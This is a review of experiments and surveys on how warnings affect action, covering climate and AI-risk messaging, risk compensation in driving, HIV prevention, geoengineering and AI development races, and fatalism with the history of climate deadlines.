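Climate change is more like AI risk than smoking is, because one person's efforts barely affect the outcome. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on climate messages, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Each participant either did one of 11 short exercises or read a passage from a literary text. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. In another, people wrote a letter for a child they knew to read in the future, describing what they were doing about the climate.

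Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies, and whether they would share on social media a fact about reducing emissions. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for particular number combinations. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. But people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policy among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change.

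This is consistent with the idea that fear without efficacy leads people to give up. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some participants may have come to see planting a tree as futile when the problem was so large. But participants may simply have had less time or patience left, since the exercises that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. These included the letter to a child and an appeal to work together, neither of which seems especially likely to cause despair.

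When the researchers adjusted for the length of each exercise, some of the negative effects remained, and five other exercises now appeared to increase planting. This analysis was exploratory, and it can't separate tiredness from helplessness. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can increase low-effort action while reducing high-effort action, but it doesn't show that fatalism caused the reduction.

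People who design warnings should probably be modest about predicting their effects. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to forecast the results for American participants. The academics were better at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

A frightening picture of the future can make people more willing to act. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 7,624 Americans who already believed in climate change to one of 17 exercises or to none. Imagining themselves living through a bad future that people could have prevented increased participants' intentions to act the most. It also made them more afraid, angrier and more convinced of the risk. Writing a letter to a child had the second-largest effect on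 intentions, close behind the first, and increased hope and determination as well as anger.

Participants who learned how much various actions reduce emissions came to see those actions as more effective but, surprisingly, were no more inclined to take them. Imagining the bad future increased people's intentions without changing how effective they thought the actions were. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient for motivating action.

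This seems to count against the theory that fear needs efficacy, but it may be partly due to how the researchers measured efficacy. They asked how much good an action would do if many people took it. Someone can be sure that the climate would benefit if everyone flew less and still think that flying less themselves would make no difference. Many players in the threshold games were in a similar position.

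The study also measured intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Participants could follow links to sign real petitions, but a programming error lost some of the data on who clicked.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a factual report, some read AI-written letters from an unnamed person in the future, and some read letters that appeared to come from their own child as an adult. At the end, each parent could make a small but real sacrifice by donating a $0.50 bonus to a charity that plants trees.

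The letters made parents feel more concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy. People who read the letters were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to donate, but that difference could easily be chance. A letter from one's own child worked no better than a letter from a stranger. In an exploratory analysis, both kinds of letter made the good future seem less likely, so a message can increase empathy while making people more pessimistic.

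These null results aren't conclusive. As planned, the main analysis included only the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios, with 659 in the factual group but 515 and 480 in the two letter groups, so people given letters were apparently more likely to stop before the end. Those who kept reading may have been more patient or more interested in the climate, which makes the groups harder to compare.

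### Warnings about AI

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested how the tone of an article about AI risk affects its readers. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because people lose control of it. The frightening version covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

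The frightening article produced the largest increases in both people's estimates of existential risk and their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. People who felt more hopeful after reading tended to support a pause less, which is a reason to be cautious about adding reassurance to every warning.

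The results for regulation were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible, and they were more supportive if they found the article credible and thought regulation would work. This fits the theory that people respond best to a threat when they believe the remedy will work. But Roniger didn't randomly assign beliefs about regulation, and people who already like regulation may be more likely to think it works.

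The study used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles might explain the differences, as a reader of Roniger's summary pointed out. Roniger also warns that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses. Still, the reported results show no sign that the frightening article made people less willing to support precautions.

Some critics worry less about fatalism than about talk of extinction drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines.

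In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in a larger experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. These results give some reason to think people can worry about a catastrophe without neglecting other problems, at least just after reading a few headlines.

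Longer exposure can shift people's views further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, followed by a longer conversation that included counterarguments and then by audience questions. The median estimate of existential risk, assuming AI companies continue largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

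People who were new to the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. If that pattern holds more widely, a warning that persuades the public may have little effect on the people who build AI, because most of them have already heard the arguments.

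The study had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend, and its two authors were the speaker and the moderator. Some participants may have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker wanted to hear. Participants also became more confident in their estimates, but this doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. A persuasive talk for the opposite view might have lowered their estimates and made them just as confident.

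Fear of extinction may be a poor way to get the public to act, even if it doesn't backfire. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. To find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was most and which was least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall.

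This ranking shows which messages people prefer, not how the messages affect them. Without a group that saw no messages, it can't show whether the extinction messages increased people's willingness to act by less than the others did, had no effect, or reduced it. People also sometimes misjudge what will motivate them. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. Each theme had only three messages, so a single unpopular one could sharply lower the average, as happened with mental health.

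Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, argue for campaigns built around everyday concerns. They explain the weakness of extinction messages partly by terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their existing views. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from that theory in their collection of fear appeals and found support for none. Extinction messages seem at least as likely to be weak because people find extinction remote or hard to believe.

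### Do forecasts and expert opinions persuade people?

Most of these messages used vivid descriptions and general claims. Calibrated estimates usually reach people as numbers or dates from experts, and there is less evidence about how people respond to those.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 Americans that experts expected AI to replace human workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. Shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment from technology, but didn't change their policy preferences.

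UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than claims of imminent disruption. If so, a more alarming forecast can have less effect because it is harder to believe. The experiment was run in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away, and it concerned jobs, so people might respond differently to a forecast of a catastrophe.

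An informal survey gives another reason to doubt that expert estimates will persuade the public. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans read arguments that AI is dangerous and gave their own probability of doom. Their estimates rose most after arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although it is one of the arguments people use most often in public.

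A reader of AI Impacts' blog pointed out that the effect on people's estimates changed direction when the survey included counterarguments. The reader suspected that people were reacting to the mere existence of a counterargument, and suggested adding a reply to each one to see whether the direction would change again. If people's estimates depend on which side they heard last, they are unlikely to be a stable basis for caution.

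### Alarm and accuracy

Almost all of these experiments vary how alarming a message is, and very few vary how accurate people's estimates are. Accurate figures can reassure some people, as they did in the coronavirus experiment, and alarm others.

A comparison of averages could miss opposite reactions to the same estimate. Suppose researchers tell participants that a panel of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Half of the participants had thought it was 1%, and the other half 30%. If the first half donate $2 more to AI safety and the second half donate $2 less, the average donation stays the same. The experiment would appear to show that the estimate had no effect, even though it changed every participant's donation.

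To avoid this, researchers would need to ask for people's estimates before correcting them, then analyze those who had guessed too low separately from those who had guessed too high. They would also need to vary what people learn about remedies. They could give one group the estimate, another evidence that a particular policy would work, a third both, and a fourth neither. This design, which none of the AI experiments above used, would test whether a higher estimate leads to action when people think something can be done and to resignation when they don't.

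They would also need to measure an action that takes participants' time or money. The climate experiments did this with tree planting and the $0.50 donation. The gloomy message reduced tree planting, while the letters had no clear effect on donations. By contrast, people can tell a researcher they support a six-month pause in AI development without giving up anything.

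## Risk compensation: what people do when they feel safer

People can also learn that a danger is smaller than they feared, or that a safeguard works. If they respond by taking more risk, they lose some of the safety they gained. Economists often call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded this way to safer cars.

### Peltzman's argument

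In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have safety features including seat belts for every occupant, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Sam Peltzman asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts. The assistant couldn't find any benefit, as Peltzman recalled in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*.

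Peltzman argued that drivers have a "demand for risk". Driving fast saves time but increases the chance of injury. A safer car makes speed less dangerous for the driver, so drivers go faster. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman as concluding that extra deaths among people outside the cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, more cautiously called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

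Suppose a device halves the harm from each accident, and drivers respond by having 30% more accidents. Total harm is then 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 of its old level, so it falls by 35% instead of 50%. Drivers have given back 15 of the 50 percentage points, or 30% of the gain. More generally, if the device removes a fraction s of the harm per accident and the number of accidents rises by a fraction a, the share of the gain that drivers give back is

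a(1 − s)/s.

This exceeds 100% when a is greater than s/(1 − s), and the device then does more harm than good. A device that halves the harm per accident backfires only if accidents more than double. One that removes 10% of the harm per accident backfires if accidents rise by more than about 11%, and one that removes 90% backfires only if accidents increase more than tenfold.

The result is worse if the device doesn't protect everyone. Suppose people in cars originally suffer 80 units of harm and pedestrians suffer 20. With the same device and the same 30% rise in accidents, harm to people in cars falls to 52 but harm to pedestrians rises to 26, so total harm falls by only 22%.

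### Seat belts and racing cars

Other economists soon disputed Peltzman's result. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but it was much smaller than the engineering gains. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. But *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, a study of airbags and antilock brakes, notes that most earlier tests had found some compensation, although those tests used aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers behaved.

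*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) tested the theory with annual data on belt use and deaths in every US state from 1983 to 1997. If belts make people drive carelessly, deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars should rise as more drivers buckle up. Cohen and Einav found no significant support for this, and belt use reduced deaths overall. The reduction was smaller than the federal road safety agency had assumed, which could reflect slight compensation, or could mean that the people who resist belts longest are the most dangerous drivers.

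The original study linked belt laws to 4–6% fewer deaths among people in cars. Anderson and colleagues (2023) reproduced that estimate in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and added 22 years of data. Their updated figure was 5–9% for laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. FORRT's replication atlas lists the replication as a success in its entry on *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*.

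Racing drivers compensate more, and their behavior is easier to measure. Weather, roads and laws complicate comparisons of ordinary drivers, but in NASCAR, an American stock-car series, researchers can follow the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars change, as Russell Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. That was too little to increase injuries, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If accidents rise in proportion to recklessness, harm falls to 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918 of its old level, so the extra recklessness cancels a little under a fifth of the safety gain.

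Formula One drivers seem to have offset the entire benefit of safety changes by driving less cautiously. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers' responses to safety rules can also endanger other people. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk.

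### HIV prevention drugs

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug people take to avoid catching HIV. It doesn't prevent chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis, so researchers can use those infections to detect riskier sex. But blinded trials can't reveal risk compensation, because participants don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo and so have no clear reason to feel safer.

McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, avoided this problem by telling everyone what they were getting. At 13 English clinics, they randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start PrEP immediately or after a year. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the group that waited. The infection rate was 86% lower in the immediate group, and this difference includes the effect of any change in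 behaviour.

Some men seem to have compensated. After a year, 21% of the immediate group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of the other group. But a quarter of participants didn't return the one-year questionnaire. The two groups also had similar rates of other infections once McCormack and colleagues allowed for the immediate group's more frequent tests. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

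Studies of PrEP outside randomised trials more often find an increase. *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies in which participants knew they were taking the drug. The odds of a sexually transmitted infection were 24% higher on PrEP, just short of statistical significance, and the odds of rectal chlamydia were 59% higher. No study found a significant rise in the share of men who had any sex without condoms. The change seems to have come mostly from men who already had sex without condoms and began to do so more often.

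However, nearly all of these studies compared people before and after they chose to start PrEP. *Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) tracked infections week by week among 1,326 users in the Copenhagen region. Infections were 35% more frequent on PrEP, after adjustment for age and testing, but the rise began 10 to 20 weeks before people started the drug. This suggests that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more risks. Compensation is still possible, because the drug might have encouraged them to continue. When the researchers left out the six months before each person started, infections were 91% more frequent on PrEP.

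More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Sexually transmitted infections among pre-exposure prophylaxis users in a Swedish multi-centre cohort* (2025) reports that earlier studies gave no conclusive evidence of compensation in condom use or number of partners. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, a review of research in West and Central Africa, cites a four-country study that linked greater PrEP use to more sex without condoms. By contrast, *Risk of sexually transmitted infections among U.S. military service members* found that the adjusted risk of infection on PrEP was about a fifth of the risk off it, though not for every type of infection.

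Even substantial compensation would leave PrEP users much safer from HIV. By the formula above, a safeguard that removes 86% of the risk per exposure backfires only if people expose themselves about seven times as often. But PrEP doesn't protect against other sexually transmitted infections, so every additional exposure adds to the risk of catching one.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with brighter clouds. Many people worry that the prospect of it will weaken support for cutting emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this worry with 2,284 Americans. Some read about climate change and geoengineering, some about climate change and ordinary ways to cut emissions, and some about racism. They hid the study's purpose by including texts and questions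 on other subjects.

Participants could then donate their earnings from the experiment to climate charities and follow links to climate petitions. They also reported their support for a carbon tax and their intentions to reduce their own emissions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect, and the study was large enough to give evidence against a meaningfully large one. The stakes were low, however, since participants could donate at most £0.45.

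Earlier results varied. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite an American experiment by Raimi and colleagues in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, and a German one by Merk and colleagues in which it increased people's willingness to pay for cuts. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd-out climate change mitigation*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) also found an increase in Americans' support for a carbon tax. Perhaps a proposal to dim the sun makes some people realise how serious climate change is. Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and found little or no effect in either direction.

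These experiments measure how people respond to reading about a safeguard, not to living with one. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models an economy that deploys geoengineering. If everyone knows the geoengineering will continue, it lowers the price of carbon, and companies have less reason to research green energy or ways to remove carbon from the air. This happens in the model even if nobody feels complacent. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about what companies would do once a safeguard changed their profits.

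### When people compensate

People can compensate for a safeguard only if they notice it and control how much risk they take, and they have a reason to compensate only if the extra risk brings a reward. These conditions fit the evidence fairly well.

| Case | Notice the safeguard? | Rewarded for risk? | Control their exposure? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing drivers | Yes | Strongly | Yes | About a fifth in NASCAR, all of it in early Formula One |
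| Drivers under seat-belt laws | Yes | Slightly | Partly | None detected |
| PrEP users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, probably in a minority |
| People who read about geoengineering | Only as an idea | Hardly | Hardly | None on average, with some results in each direction |

A few cases can't prove the pattern, and people in the same situation may also respond differently. In *Unraveling the Peltzman Effect*, Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2023) used data from an online racing simulator to argue that researchers need to account for drivers' skills and other attributes.

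AI developers resemble the racing drivers. They build and test their own safeguards, they can gain a great deal by being first, and they decide when to train and release a system. But a safeguard leads people to take more risk only if fear of the danger was holding them back, which was true of the drivers and may not be true of some developers. A better safeguard can't speed up a company that already moves as fast as its chips and money allow.

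### Compensation in AI development

Research on AI and risk compensation consists mostly of models and analogies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares narrow technical fixes for AI with seat belts that encourage riskier driving, but doesn't measure the effect. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies the idea to groups of language models, but their behaviour is little evidence of how the people who build them behave. The laboratory race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran gave no clear evidence for or against compensation.

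The most detailed calculation is in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Finishing earlier gives a company a better chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. In the baseline, each company uses half its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan chose these numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

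The table shows what happens when the same safety effort produces more or less knowledge.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies keep their pace | Computing power they then choose for capability research | Risk at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × baseline | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 × baseline | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 × baseline | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% |
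| 2 × baseline | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% |

When safety research becomes more productive, the companies speed up, which cancels 26–34% of the safety gain, about the same share as for the drivers in the worked example. The companies would still be much safer than before. In Stafford and colleagues' race model, by contrast, making a technology safer can increase the total danger because states use it more.

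The top row shows that companies also speed up when safety research becomes less productive, so speeding up doesn't always mean that developers feel safe. In Gan's model, a company delays only if an extra month of safety learning removes enough danger to justify falling behind. The month removes too little danger when safety research works very well, because little danger remains, and when it works badly, because the company learns too little.

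Requiring more safety work has a similar result. If every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, capability research rises from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. If the companies also follow a common limit on capability research, the risk falls to 4.1%. The model holds each company's split of computing power constant over time and leaves out revenue from customers along the way, so the exact figures mean little. But it makes sense that a safety requirement achieves more when companies can't respond to it by speeding up capability research.

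*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that build general-purpose AI and specialists that adapt it. In the model, weak safety standards can backfire if they apply only to the specialists, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. The backfiring results from bargaining between companies, not from anyone feeling safer, so it isn't quite risk compensation.

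Compensation is most dangerous when people overrate the safeguard, because they respond to the safety they think they have. Suppose developers believe a new method halves the risk from each system they release, but it removes only 10%. If they release 30% more systems, the expected harm rises to 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 times its old level. An accurate estimate would have given them much less reason to speed up. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so developers who feel safer can't yet check whether the risk has fallen.

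## Surveys of fatalism and the record of climate warnings

The experiments with warnings measured how people respond soon after a message. Beliefs held for years may work differently, and most of the evidence about them comes from surveys. Many people already expect a global catastrophe, so researchers can check whether they want more or less done about it than other people do.

### People who expect the world to end

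*End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the United States and Canada, with 2,079 participants in six pilot studies and then 1,409 Americans in a preregistered main survey. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of people in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited from six religious and nonreligious groups, so the figure may not match the whole country. But *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (StudyFinds, 2026) cites national polls in which 29–39% of Americans said they were living in the end times.

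Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by "the end of the world" some people mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the destruction of the planet. The researchers therefore wrote a 25-item questionnaire covering five dimensions of belief: how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much personal influence one has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

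Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included AI). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also reported their support for three extreme responses: spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

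| Belief | How people who held it more strongly tended to respond |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Saw global risks as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | Saw global risks as more severe |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supported extreme action less |
| I have some influence over it | Supported extreme action more |
| It will be a good thing | Tolerated more risk and also supported extreme action more |

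Accounts of the study differ on whether believing that humans will cause the end of the world was linked to support for action. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* links support for extreme action to the belief that the end is both near and caused by humans. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, links the belief in human causes only to seeing the risks as more severe.

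People who expected the end soon were not more likely to give up. This counts against Growiec and Prettner's "paradox of doom", in which people who recognise a high risk of extinction lose interest in the future. People who believed that God decides the outcome were more passive, which makes sense if they think nobody can change a divine plan. The result for people who welcome the end is harder to explain, and it remained after the researchers accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Perhaps people who look forward to the end of the present order are also more willing to overthrow it.

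That possibility points to a weakness in the measure. Drastic steps such as martial law and revolution aren't necessarily cautious, and people can support them in a survey without facing any consequences. The survey also can't show that the beliefs caused the responses. It took place entirely in the United States, and UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that the researchers didn't test the link with risk responses in Canada.

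People may also not fully believe what they tell pollsters. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world thought the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, but few of them seem to have taken out large loans they never expected to repay. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* (December 2025) found that a quarter of Americans thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction, but only 16% expected it to do them a large amount of harm in the next 50 years. Some may think extinction is more than 50 years away, while others may be expressing how serious the problem feels.

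### Fear and dread

Different kinds of alarm may also be associated with different responses. A British team that took part in the 63-country climate experiment asked its 418 participants how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. Support for climate policies was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. The other eight emotions, including hope, anger and helplessness, had no clear link with policy support. Taken together, the ten emotions didn't significantly predict how many pages of the tedious tree-planting task people completed.

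The researchers suggest that dread may be a more intense fear that saps motivation. But they estimated the effect of each emotion while holding the others constant. Support for policy was about 0.20 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of fear, and 0.24 lower for each additional standard deviation of dread. Since fear and dread usually rise together, their effects would largely cancel in most people.

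The finding is also fragile. With ten emotions and three outcomes, there were 30 possible links, and one or two would probably look significant by luck alone. Together, the emotions and gender explained only about 5% of the variation in policy support. Participants rated their emotions after answering the policy questions and doing the task, so the study can't establish that the emotions came first.

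### How many people think it is too late

Climate doomism is the belief that catastrophic warming is inevitable and it is too late to do anything useful about it. This is close to what fatalism means here, and pollsters have asked about it in several countries.

| Survey | Who | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, early 2026 | 31 countries | Climate change is beyond our control and it's too late to do anything | 25% agree, 48% disagree |
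| Ipsos, early 2026 | United States | Same | 21% agree, 48% disagree |
| YouGov, December 2025 | United States | Which view is closest to yours? | 9% chose "too late to avoid the worst effects" |
| George Mason University, spring 2025 | United States | It's already too late to do anything about global warming | 60% disagree |

The international figures come from Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026), which surveyed 23,704 people. In India, 62% agreed, far above the average, while Britain and Canada were lowest, at 17%. India and Japan were the only countries where more people agreed than disagreed. The spring 2025 figure comes from George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025).

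The two American estimates of doomism are hard to reconcile. YouGov's claim that we can no longer avoid the worst effects is weaker than Ipsos's claim that we can no longer do anything, so more people should accept it. Fewer than half as many did. Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. YouGov offered alternatives, including that people could still avoid the worst with drastic changes, which 40% chose. YouGov's lower figure is probably closer to the share of committed fatalists.

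Far more people are pessimistic without being fatalistic. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about six in ten Americans expect that countries won't do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Among Democrats, the share rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026. But in the YouGov survey, 61% of Democrats said that drastic changes could still prevent those effects. If both figures describe the same population, at least 30% of Democrats think the world can avoid the worst effects but won't. They consider the danger high and still have a reason to act.

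### Whether despair comes before inaction

People who think climate change can't be solved report doing less about it. *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* found a correlation of 0.48 between seeing the problem as intractable and not acting on it. However, participants reported their current beliefs and their actions over the previous six months, so despair might have caused their inaction, or they might have decided that the problem was hopeless partly to excuse it.

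*We despair* (Bird, 2023), a doctoral thesis, found the opposite correlation. It examined despair about political problems that people regard as both unjust and unlikely to change. In surveys about climate change in Australia and racial inequality in the United States, people who felt more of this despair took part in more collective action, both conventional and radical, although Bird had expected despair to reduce conventional action. They also reported more stress and burnout.

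Correlations like these can mislead because people who care about a problem are more likely both to despair and to act. In a population of 100 committed and 100 uncommitted people, for example, despair could lower everyone's chance of joining a protest by 10 percentage points and still be more common among protesters than among everyone else.

| Group | Despairing people who protest | Other people who protest |
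|---|---|---|
| Committed | 36 of 60 (60%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Uncommitted | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Everyone | 37 of 70 (53%) | 46 of 130 (35%) |

In this invented population, despairing people protest much more than others, even though despair makes each of them less likely to. A survey that didn't measure commitment would get the direction of the effect wrong.

*When the Smoke Will Not Clear* (2025) surveyed the same 871 people in February, May and August 2020, after Australia's worst bushfires in decades. The researchers separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person, so they could test whether someone who felt more despair than usual in February intended to do less than usual in May. They found little sign of this. The results suggested instead that taking collective action and being in poor psychological health both led to more despair later.

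This is the best evidence here about which comes first. It goes against the idea that despair makes people quit, but it isn't conclusive. Six months may be too short for people to burn out, the pandemic began between the first two surveys, and the responses measured what people intended to do. Something else that changed over those months could also have affected both despair and action.

Belief in climate change and belief that personal action can make a difference may reinforce each other. *Longitudinal relations between belief in climate change and environmental efficacy* found partial support for each belief predicting the other a year later in a New Zealand panel of 13,918 people. Some activists carry on without much hope of success. Those in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* often gave other reasons for staying, such as friendship, a sense of purpose, and relief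 from anxiety.

### The twelve-year deadline

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The report projected that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. In scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5°C, net carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached zero around 2050.

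News coverage turned this into a deadline. A Guardian headline said the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. In January 2019 the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum that in less than 12 years people would be unable to undo their mistakes. The same month, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if people didn't address climate change, though she later said she hadn't meant it literally.

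The IPCC had estimated what it would take to meet one target. It hadn't predicted a catastrophe in 2030 or said that action after 2030 would be useless. Warming of 1.6°C is worse than 1.5°C but better than 2°C, whatever the date. Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030.

Much public and government action followed the report. Organisers counted more than 7 million people at climate strikes in September 2019. Within days of the report, Britain asked its official advisers for a new long-term target, and in June 2019 it made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal requirement. The European Union adopted a similar goal, and China promised carbon neutrality by 2060. The deadline can't explain all of this, because Thunberg had begun her school strike two months before the report came out.

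Emissions did not follow the targets. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by about 5% in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy, and have since risen to new records. To meet the 2030 target, the world would now have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions roughly in half in about four years. Emissions might have been higher without the warnings, but there is no way to check.

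### When a deadline passes

The 2030 deadline is still ahead, but others have passed. In 2007 Rajendra Pachauri, then head of the IPCC, said that action after 2012 would be too late. In March 2009 the future King Charles III said the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour, a period that ended in July 2017. In both cases campaigners later set new deadlines, and critics of climate policy still quote the old ones as failed predictions.

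Once such a deadline passes, a person who took it literally can conclude that the warning was false or that the cause is lost, and either conclusion gives them less reason to act. A deadline can therefore create urgency until it passes and then make the people who set it less credible, even if the science behind it was sound.

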